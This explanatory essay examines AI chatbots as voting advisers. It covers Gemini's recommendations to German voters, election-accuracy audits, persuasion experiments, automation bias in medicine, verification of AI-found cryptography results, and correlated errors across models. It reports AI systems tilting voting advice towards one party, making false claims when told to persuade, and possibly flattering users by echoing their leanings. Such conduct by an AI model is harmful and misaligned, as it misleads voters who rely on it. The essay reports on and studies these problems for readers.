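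### Gemini's advice to 6,022 German voters

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do the job of a *voting advice application*, a website that compares a user's answers on policy with party positions and ranks the parties. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat is one of the most popular. These websites usually publish their method, but they mainly attract young, educated people who already follow politics. Chatbots could reach voters who would never look for such a website.

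The test used survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. They had given their positions on taxes versus social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth, each on a scale from 1 to 11, and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. Gemini had to name the party each person should vote for, using only these answers.

Atkinson and Saproza judged the recommendations by *congruence*, which measures how closely a party's positions match a voter's, weighted by how much each issue matters to that voter:

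congruence = −(w₁|x₁ − z₁| + w₂|x₂ − z₂| + w₃|x₃ − z₃|)

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position as judged by experts on the country, and w is the issue's importance to the voter. A perfect match scores zero, and every disagreement lowers the score. The following example uses an imaginary voter, Lena, and two imaginary parties.

| Issue | Importance to Lena | Lena | Party A | Party B |
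|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Immigration | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Climate and growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Party B agrees with Lena exactly on two issues but is four points away on the one she cares about most, so it scores −(5 × 4) = −20. Party A is one or two points away on every issue and scores −(5 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 2) = −15. If Lena voted for B and Gemini would have recommended A, following that advice would have raised her congruence by 5 points, the same gain as being one point closer to her party on an issue of the highest importance.

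For just over half the real voters, Gemini named a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for. For just over a third it named the same party, and for just over 10% it named a worse match. The average gain was 7.84 points, equivalent to roughly a point and a half on an issue of the highest importance.

This comparison favours Gemini, because the score covers only the three issues on which Gemini had information. The voters could also care about pensions or the record of the outgoing government, and someone who chose a party for those reasons may appear to have missed a better match. A harder test compares Gemini with a standard matching model, which always picks the party with the highest congruence. Gemini picked the same party as the model for just under 70% of voters. For the rest, another party would have fitted their stated views better than Gemini's choice.

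The predicted gain was 43% higher for the voters least interested in politics than for the most interested, and 32% higher for the least educated than for the most educated. Gemini's advice fell short of the matching model by about as much for every group, so these voters gained more because their own votes had been further from their stated views. Novices in Lau and Redlawsk's mock campaigns seemed to infer little from party labels and endorsements. A chatbot can make that inference for the voter, but it needs the voter's views as input, and here a survey had already turned those views into six numbers. People who seldom think about politics may find it hardest to supply those views themselves.

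Gemini's mistakes also favoured one party. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, about 1.5 times as often as the matching model did, while only 15% reported having voted for it. It recommended the far-left party Die Linke to under 2%, compared with the model's 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the model had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the pro-business FDP. So Gemini usually chose a party on the correct side of the political spectrum, but sometimes the wrong one. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training text, or that Gemini may treat the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, but could not establish the cause. *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds* reports that popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, also tend to favour certain parties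 when users ask whom to vote for.

When Atkinson and Saproza repeated the whole test, each party's share of the recommendations was almost identical, so the tilt towards the AfD was not due to chance. But 15% of voters would have been recommended a different party if they had simply asked again.

### A chatbot limited to the official guide

A voter can also use a chatbot to learn what a measure does and then decide for herself how to vote. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested this in *BallotBot* before California's November 2024 election. Their chatbot, BallotBot, used a small OpenAI model and answered from the state's 144-page official voter guide. They assigned each of 1,463 California voters one of three propositions, on the minimum wage, rent control, or penalties for theft and drug crimes. A random half could use BallotBot, and the rest had a digital copy of the guide. Participants could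 consult the chatbot or guide they were given while answering questions about their proposition.

BallotBot did not improve answers to basic questions, which the opening of the guide covered. On questions that required further reading, its users were 18% more accurate, 10% faster, and about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. When participants could look up something they had called important to their decision, those with BallotBot spent 80% longer doing so and were 73% more likely to then explore other propositions.

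A week later, the two groups took a similar quiz without either tool and scored about the same. The chatbot had helped people find facts but not remember them. That matters to someone who votes from memory at a polling station, though it may not to someone who fills in a postal ballot at home with the chatbot open.

Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on turnout or on the share voting Yes, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest one. Both groups had access to the same official facts, so BallotBot could change a vote only if the voter would otherwise have missed or misread a relevant fact in the guide. Less educated voters might have more trouble with the guide and benefit more from a chatbot, but four in five participants were highly educated.

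BallotBot's users also knew where its answers came from, whereas ordinary chatbots draw on the whole internet. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that election tools should ideally use a curated, verified database. But Velez thought critics should consider what voters would do otherwise, since few will spend hours researching candidates at the county clerk's office. A year earlier, Velez would have recommended an internet search instead, but the AI tools were becoming more accurate.

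### Why the accuracy audits disagree

Three audits in 2026 put the share of bad answers to election questions at 0%, 29% and 90%. They used different questions and different definitions of a bad answer.

The lowest figure comes from States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), which tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries on routine questions, such as how to register and who was running. In late 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. A second round in early 2026 found none. But States United counted an answer as wrong only if official sources contradicted a factual claim in it. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and these omissions did not count as errors. During the second round, Google also began replacing its summaries with bare lists of links, which contain few claims that could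 be false. At least 79 of the 402 answers were such lists.

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested six chatbots in June on voting rules in ten states. They set a higher standard by also failing answers that were out of date or left out something that could make a person lose her vote, such as a required step. Of the English answers, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. The failure rate ranged from 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 39% for Meta's Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong date for election day. The overall failure rate was 29% in English and 45% in Spanish. The researchers chose the states partly because of recent rule changes and lawsuits, so chatbots would probably do better in a typical state.

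The highest figure comes from the company Forum AI. It asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet counted as a flaw, according to Anchor Change, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts.

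| Audit | Questions | What counted as failure | Failed | Factually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, second round | Routine questions about voting and candidates | A false claim | 0% | 0% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, in English | Voting rules, often recently changed | A false, outdated or incomplete answer | 29% | 6%, plus 6% outdated |
| Forum AI, reported by Bloomberg Law | Election news | An error, bias or a poor source | 90% | Nearly 36% |

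Suppose Rosa asks a chatbot how to vote by post. It gives the right deadline, leaves out that she must sign the envelope, and cites a foreign state-controlled website. States United would find no error, de la Fuente and colleagues would mark the answer incomplete, and Forum AI could fail it for its source.

The definitions explain only part of the difference, because the rates still range from 0% to nearly 36% when only factual errors count. The questions probably explain most of the rest. A registration deadline has one right answer on an official website, while a question about a campaign controversy may require a chatbot to combine several conflicting news reports, and each added claim is another chance to make a mistake.

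Chatbots were better at resisting false claims in the questions. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions based on misleading election claims, no model endorsed the claims more than 4% of the time. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives about three quarters of the time. One expert said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with an ordinary search engine.

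None of these audits tested the kind of forecast Rosa needs, such as whether a measure would lower her electricity bill. A chatbot that reliably gives the date of an election may still predict such effects poorly.

### Chatbots told to persuade

Unlike the audits, two large studies published in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025 examined what happens when someone tells a chatbot to take sides.

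The *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, covered presidential elections in the United States and Poland, a federal election in Canada, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In the three elections, participants talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025) report that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. According to Particle News, the effects in Canada and Poland were about ten points. Around a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

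The 3.9 points measure movement along the preference scale, not the percentage of Trump's voters who changed sides. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 still strongly prefers Trump. The shift matters most for people already close to the middle.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the *Science* study, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

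Campaigns may not need the largest models either. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, and used it to choose from at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching the effect of a much larger commercial model.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." More likely, the models ran out of good evidence. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*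 that the chatbots in the *Nature* experiments were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions, even though, according to Nature Asia (2025), they had been explicitly told to be truthful.

This makes it harder for voters to protect themselves by judging the arguments, as Boudreau and McCubbins's students did. Few people could check 25 political claims during a nine-minute conversation. True claims should move a voter closer to the choice she would make with full information, and false ones can move her further from it, but she may feel that she is learning in either case.

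The effects might differ in a real campaign. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have put them on guard, but they had also agreed to a conversation that many voters would never start. A chatbot that people believed was neutral could be more persuasive than one they knew was an advocate.

### What a voter can know about a chatbot

Advice is worth following if the adviser is likely to know the answer and to share the voter's interests. A chatbot can probably tell Rosa what Measure 12 would change, especially if it works from the official text. It is less reliable on recently changed rules and on candidates who get little news coverage. Velez cautioned that current tools probably favour more vocal candidates. If a chatbot bases its forecast of Rosa's bill on the same two reports that divided the economists, it may add little to what she has already heard.

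A chatbot's interests are harder to judge because it has no electricity bill. Rosa can't work out what it stands to gain, the way California drivers could with insurance companies in 1988, so she has to consider the interests of the company that trained it and writes its instructions. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI, told NPR that companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources, so it is hard to know what biases shape the answers. OpenAI says it monitors its models to keep ChatGPT politically neutral, but Rosa can't check this.

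The company behind a chatbot could lose customers if people caught it steering votes, but that risk deters it only if somebody would notice. The company may also care about the result. An AI company that runs large data centres has a stake in how a state prices electricity, and a ballot measure to regulate AI would create a more obvious conflict of interest.

A chatbot can also mislead a voter by telling her what she wants to hear. Batista warned that it might select information that reinforces a person's existing leaning: "So you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." Suppose Rosa's first hunch about a measure is right 60% of the time, and a chatbot's independent judgement is right 80% of the time. If the two agree, she can be 86% sure they are right. But if the chatbot repeats her hunch half the time instead of judging independently, she should be only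 69% sure when they agree. She can reduce this risk by describing her bills and her mother's dialysis machine without revealing which way she leans.

She has no similar defence against a tilt like Gemini's towards the AfD. Each German voter would have seen only one recommendation, usually for a party on roughly their own side of politics. Atkinson and Saproza found the pattern only by comparing thousands of recommendations. Independent audits can therefore give voters a track record they could not compile themselves.

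But the answers Rosa gets may differ from those in an audit. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question with no chat history, but a real user may have months of chats that influence the reply. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports on researchers studying such differences. They think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about bias, but one of them, Adam Berinsky, warned voters against treating AI as a neutral source. Companies can also change a chatbot after an audit or during one, as Google did while States United was collecting answers.

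## Advisers who rely on AI analysis they cannot check

Rosa may depend on AI even if she never opens a chatbot. Suppose the consumer association's economist gives an AI system the forty pages of Measure 12 and ten years of price data. The system forecasts that bills like Rosa's will fall by $8 a month. The economist can't follow how it reached that figure, but she trusts it and passes it on, and the association recommends a Yes.

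Experts relied on work they couldn't check long before AI. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher Hardwig described a physics experiment whose results appeared in a paper with 99 authors. None of them had the time or all the skills to do the work alone, so each relied on others' measurements and calculations. Hardwig concluded from such cases that if Rosa has good reason to think an expert has good reason to believe something, then she has good reason to believe it too, even if she could never follow the expert's reasoning. Someone who refused to believe anything she hadn't checked would often end up with worse beliefs than someone who trusted the right people.

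Hardwig did not think this kind of trust amounts to having evidence, and Goldman quotes a later paper in which Hardwig called it "at least partially blind". Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, argues that this makes Hardwig's account inconsistent, because scientists depend on each other just as laypeople depend on scientists. If a colleague's word is not evidence, a physicist who relies on it has no evidence to pass on. It is simpler to treat testimony as evidence whose strength depends on how reliable the speaker is. On this view, the economist doesn't have to understand the AI's forecast to be justified in passing it on, but she needs some idea of how often such forecasts are right.

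AI makes that harder to know. In the physics experiment, somebody understood each part of the work. A colleague could ask that person why she had thrown out a measurement, and she had a reputation to lose. The economist can ask the AI system for its reasons, but she can't be sure the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the forecast. The system may also lack a record she could rely on instead. People trust a thermometer without knowing any physics because it has given the right temperature thousands of times, but the AI system may never have forecast the effects of a law like Measure 12.

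AI also makes expert work easier to imitate. A long report with a full bibliography used to show that somebody had spent weeks on the question. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government, after an academic noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. The corrected version disclosed the use of generative AI, and the government department said the recommendations had not changed. Invented references are among the easiest errors to catch, since a reader only has to look for the title, while a bad assumption inside a forecast is much harder to spot.

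### How reliability falls along a chain

A simple model shows what Rosa can expect from advice of this kind. Let a be the probability that the AI's analysis picks the option that is better for her, and c the probability that the association shares her interests. An association that shares them passes the result on, and one whose interests conflict with hers recommends the opposite. Rosa therefore hears the right answer if the analysis is right and a friend passes it on, or if the analysis is wrong and an opponent reverses it. The probability that the cue is right is

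ac + (1 − a)(1 − c) = 1/2 + 2(a − 1/2)(c − 1/2).

This is the earlier formula for how often advice is right, with 2a − 1 in place of k. An analysis that is right 90% of the time is as useful as an adviser who knows the answer 80% of the time and otherwise guesses.

If a and c are both 0.9, the cue is right 82% of the time. If Rosa hears about the recommendation only from her brother, and he also has a 0.9 chance of sharing her interests, the figure falls to 75.6%. Each additional 0.9 link removes a fifth of the remaining advantage over a coin toss. With ten probabilities of 0.9 in the chain, Rosa would be right only 55% of the time, although every link looks trustworthy on its own. She can avoid some of this loss by shortening the chain, for example by reading the association's recommendation herself.

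The formula also shows that Rosa gains little from a better AI analysis if she has doubts about who is passing it on. If c is only 0.6, raising a from 0.9 to a perfect 1 improves the cue from 58% to 60%. Raising c from 0.6 to 0.9 while a stays at 0.9 improves it to 82%.

It also doesn't follow that the association should avoid AI. Without it, the economist might make her own forecast and be right 75% of the time. With c at 0.9, Rosa's cue would then be right 70% of the time, compared with 82% when the economist passes on an AI analysis she doesn't understand. Avoiding AI would keep someone who understands the question in the chain, but Rosa would vote wrongly more often.

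The model simplifies a good deal. An association with opposing interests might stay silent about an unwelcome result instead of reversing it. The links may also fail together, for example if the association chose its AI system because the system tends to give answers the association likes.

### When a check does more harm than good

An obvious safeguard is for the economist to review the AI's answer and overrule it when it looks wrong. Suppose she reverses a share d of its wrong answers and a share w of its right ones. Its accuracy then changes from a to

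a + (1 − a)d − aw,

so her review helps only if (1 − a)d is greater than aw. When the AI is right 90% of the time, d has to be more than nine times as large as w.

Suppose an adviser corrects 40% of the AI's mistakes and wrongly overrules 5% of its correct answers. If the AI gets 70 out of 100 questions right, she corrects 12 of its 30 mistakes and spoils 3.5 right answers, so accuracy rises to 78.5%. If the AI gets 90 right, she corrects 4 mistakes and spoils 4.5 right answers, so accuracy falls slightly, to 89.5%. Her judgement hasn't changed, but there are fewer mistakes to find and more right answers to spoil. If the AI were 99% accurate, her review would improve accuracy only if she overruled fewer than about one in 250 right answers.

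Medicine has some of the best measurements of how well professionals do this, because researchers can compare a diagnosis with a known answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating. Its last column uses the formula above to calculate the AI accuracy beyond which such radiologists would do better to copy every suggestion.

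| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Copying is better if the AI's accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so the very experienced radiologists did about one percentage point better than someone who copied every suggestion would have, and the others did worse. The wrong suggestions caused most of the visible damage, but the radiologists also rejected almost a fifth of the right ones. A hospital's system would probably make fewer mistakes than this invented one, so the radiologists' corrections would be even less useful on average.

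Research on chatbots suggests a similar problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians got 70.8% of answers right on their own and 82.6% with an LLM, but they were poor at telling when to trust it. They kept a correct answer against wrong LLM advice only 64.6% of the time, and switched from a wrong answer to the LLM's correct one only 64.3% of the time.

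Citations seemed to make the physicians trust the LLM more without making them more discerning. When its advice came with a supporting citation, they accepted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. Answers with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a policy report with many references could easily have the same effect on a journalist or a legislator's aide who doesn't open them.

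Randomised trials have also found that a doctor with an AI is not reliably better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer and did not automatically beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but again did not automatically beat the AI alone. If doctors caught most of the AI's errors and left its correct answers alone, they should have clearly outperformed it.

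Asking the AI to explain itself is not a reliable remedy. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to verify. On Measure 12, the economist would therefore rely on the AI most where she is least able to notice a mistake.

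Doctors have years of practice at diagnosing patients without AI and often learn later whether they were right, while a policy aide who summarises an energy bill may have neither advantage. But an aide may have a week to look into one forecast, and doctors in these experiments had far less time for each case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls excessive reliance on automated output *automation bias* and reports that it seems to vary with the task, the design of the system and how accountable the user is. The medical percentages are therefore a poor guide to the exact error rate of a party's research office, but they are a good reason to doubt that a human reviewer makes an AI analysis safe just by reading it.

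A reviewer can avoid some of the harm without reversing the AI's answer. If the AI's forecast looks odd, the economist can run it again with different assumptions, ask another specialist, or tell members that she is unsure. She can also focus on the mistakes that would hurt people most, since the formula gives small and disastrous errors equal weight.

### Penalties and honest mistakes

A large enough penalty for lying can make a speaker believable, but it doesn't improve the economist's advice, because she believes the AI's forecast and would say the same thing without the penalty. The $15 penalty in Boudreau's experiment helped the students only because the endorser had seen the correct answer.

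Penalizing a speaker for being wrong, whatever she believed, might at least encourage her to be careful. Suppose the association would lose $100,000 in membership fees if its recommendation turned out to be wrong, and an outside review costs $20,000 and catches half of all mistakes. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the review saves the association an average of $5,000, so it isn't worth paying for. The penalty would have to exceed $400,000 to change that, or $2 million if the AI is wrong only 2% of the time. As AI improves, advisers therefore have less reason to pay for a review, even if the remaining mistakes are very harmful to voters.

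This also assumes that somebody eventually discovers the mistake, which may never happen with a law like Measure 12. A penalty high enough to make the association careful might also stop it from giving recommendations.

An adviser should sometimes give no answer, but AI seems to make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. A voter loses useful information when an adviser who would once have admitted being unsure gives a confident answer instead.

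Verification works better than penalties here, because it can correct honest mistakes as well as lies. But it is hard to find someone who can check an analysis that the adviser could not.

### The lattice cryptography results

Outsiders did find ways to check a very difficult piece of AI work in November 2026. The AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. An internal version of its Claude model had found the results. One paper proves that a quantum computer could solve certain lattice problems much faster than anyone had known. Two US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems of the same kind. About 70% of browser traffic to the internet company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin,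 2026). Someone who runs a bank's website had to decide whether to keep using ML-KEM but could not follow the proof, just as Rosa cannot forecast electricity prices.

Anthropic published the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Apart from rare software bugs, Lean accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, regardless of who wrote them or why. In the terms used above, d is close to 1 and w is close to 0, so this check is worth having however good the AI is.

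Lean checks only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor explain in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that someone still has to make sure the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 290 AI-written papers that OpenAI had released with Lean code, and finds that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could have assumed so. Martin reports that AI models had compared the formal statements with the text for Anthropic's papers. Any specialist who doubts the match can make the same comparison, which is still far easier than checking a long proof.

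The bank also needed to know whether the attack threatened the encryption it was using, which no proof in the papers could settle. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16, two weeks before publication. Some of these cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel whose 21 members serve in a personal capacity.

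The panel published its verdict alongside the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack is much slower against the current standards than previously known attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. The new method is faster only on much larger versions of the problem than anyone uses. Even against the weakest versions of the standards, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The panel advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, use the highest security level they could support, and combine methods that depend on different mathematics. On December 3 the US standards agency, NIST (2026), announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards.

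The panel itself used AI models to improve the attack and estimate the resources it would need, so part of the reassurance also came from AI. But the attack would still be hopeless even if that estimate were too high by a factor of a trillion trillion. This margin protects against a miscalculation but not against a new idea, and the panel expected researchers to improve the attack in the near future. It left open whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards.

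The advice reached the bank's manager from an AI model through cryptographers and a government agency. In the earlier calculation, each extra intermediary made the advice less reliable because the intermediaries only passed it on. Here, the cryptographers and the agency added information of their own in public, where other specialists could correct them.

Another set of discoveries announced that week shows how much depended on publication. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US security agencies disclosed on December 2 that AI companies had told them about weaknesses in encryption now in use. The agencies described no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that they would not publish their methods. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*,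 complains that the public had to work from "breadcrumbs". NIST's statement of confidence seemed to address only the published lattice results.

The companies had a good reason for secrecy, since a published attack could help criminals before anyone had time to replace the encryption. But secrecy meant outsiders had to judge the people making the claim instead of the claim itself. One useful sign was that Anthropic and OpenAI now planned to replace their own encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms this is costly effort, and it suggests that the companies believe their own warning. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because a company that was honestly mistaken would spend the money too.

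### Which policy analyses allow such checks

A forecast about Measure 12 can't be proved like a theorem, but parts of it may be almost as easy to check. The association can ask its AI system for a spreadsheet or a short program that produces the forecast, instead of only the result. Anyone could then run it and change the assumptions. Much like a Lean proof, it would show that the $8 follows from the assumptions, but people would still need other kinds of evidence that the assumptions are true.

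| Part of the analysis | What outsiders can do before the vote |
|---|---|
| What the measure's text changes | Read the clauses that the analysis cites |
| Rosa's bill if her habits stay the same | Recalculate it from her meter readings and the new prices |
| How many households will use more power at night | Compare the figure with results from places that already charge by the hour |
| Wholesale electricity prices in five years | Examine the forecaster's record, if there is one |
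| Whether most people's savings justify higher bills for some | Decide for themselves, since this is a value judgement |

Suppose Rosa uses 500 units of electricity a month at a flat price of 20 cents, so she pays $100. Measure 12 would charge 30 cents in the early evening, when she uses 150 units, and 15 cents at other times. If she changed nothing, she would pay $45 for the evening and $52.50 for the rest, saving $2.50. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this. To save the full $8, she would have to move about 37 units, a quarter of her evening use, to cheaper hours. The AI may have assumed that she will. Rosa knows better than the AI or the economist whether she would run the washing machine at midnight, and she knows that her mother can't move her dialysis to another time.

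So even if nobody in the chain can check the whole analysis, it can still give Rosa a figure she can confirm and an assumption she can judge. This works because her bill depends on a few simple quantities. It would work much less well for a measure on pension fund design, where the result depends on decades of investment returns, or for a claim that longer prison sentences will reduce crime, where nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Different AI forecasts of such effects may all be plausible, and there may be no way to test before the vote which is right.

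Advisers may also lack the time to check an analysis. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, expected it to take weeks or months to work out what the new attack meant for the standards, and advised organisations not to rush into changes in the meantime. Voters can't postpone an election while specialists finish their work. If a campaign releases a complicated AI forecast three days before the vote, advisers can't realistically check it in time, even if the campaign publishes every line of code.

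When forecasts can be checked only by waiting, advisers could start building a track record early. The association could publish its AI system's predictions of wholesale prices for each month of the campaign, and voters could compare them with the actual prices. Six good monthly forecasts would be only modest evidence about prices five years ahead, when the weather, fuel costs and power plants may all have changed. But they would give the economist and Rosa a better reason for trust than the AI's confidence.

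## Shared errors when rival advisers use the same AI models

Rosa doesn't have to wait for a track record if she can compare several advisers. Suppose the tenants' union and the small-business federation also take a position on Measure 12. If the consumer association makes a mistake, the other two may outvote it, and if the three disagree, she learns that the question is harder than it looks from any one leaflet. But this works only if the advisers make different mistakes, and they may start making the same ones if all three give the forty pages to the same AI model.

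### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for asking several advisers rests on Condorcet's *jury theorem*, which defenders of large electorates also use. The theorem applies to a group choosing between two options, one of which is right. It assumes that each member has the same probability p of choosing correctly, that p is above one half, and that members' mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. The majority of an odd-numbered group is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

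Suppose each of Rosa's three advisers is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three repeat the answer of one AI model that is right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

The same numbers can apply to a whole election. Suppose three equally large groups of voters share the same interests, and each group follows a different adviser. The majority of the three recommendations then decides whether Measure 12 passes. If the advisers are independent, one adviser's mistake leads its followers to vote against their interests but usually leaves the result unchanged. One mistake in a model that all three advisers share changes every vote and decides the result.

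### How many sources ten advisers amount to

Most advisers fall somewhere between full independence and copying. They have *correlated errors*, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same questions, so their agreement proves less than it seems to. Researchers measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the advisers' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses ρ to calculate how many independent sources a group of n advisers is worth:

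effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula compares groups of advisers by how much their share of right answers varies from one question to the next. When advisers are independent, this variation shrinks in proportion to their number because individual mistakes average out. Shared mistakes don't average out, and *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that if ρ stays above zero, some variation remains however many advisers there are. At ρ = 0.5, ten advisers count as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand count as slightly less than two.

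Voters hear from two rivals more often than from ten advisers. Suppose Rosa starts out thinking Yes and No are equally likely to be right, and two groups that are each right 80% of the time both recommend Yes. If the groups err independently, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so Rosa can be 94% (64/68) confident in Yes. If both groups repeat the same model's answer, the second recommendation adds no information, and she should be only 80% confident.

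| Correlation between errors | Ten advisers count as | Confidence when two advisers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% |

The effective number can still mislead when there are three or more advisers, because it depends only on how pairs of them behave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that groups with the same accuracy and the same pairwise correlations can differ in how often everyone is wrong at once. Suppose three advisers are each wrong 20% of the time and every pair is wrong together 4% of the time, so that ρ is 0. The three may never all be wrong at once, in which case unanimous advice is always right. Or the third may be wrong whenever the other two are, and then unanimous advice is wrong about one time in 13. A voter who sees three groups agree would need to know which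 case applies, but she can't work that out from the average correlation.

### Measurements of shared error

Two advisers can use models from different companies and still share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

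People who have never met can also agree on a wrong answer more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong answers are tempting. But tempting answers can't easily explain why some pairs of models shared more errors than others. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same basic design. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

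More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Their measure removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on at least 80% of questions. The trend was not mainly due to hard questions. Better models make fewer mistakes in total, but a second model is less likely to catch those that remain.

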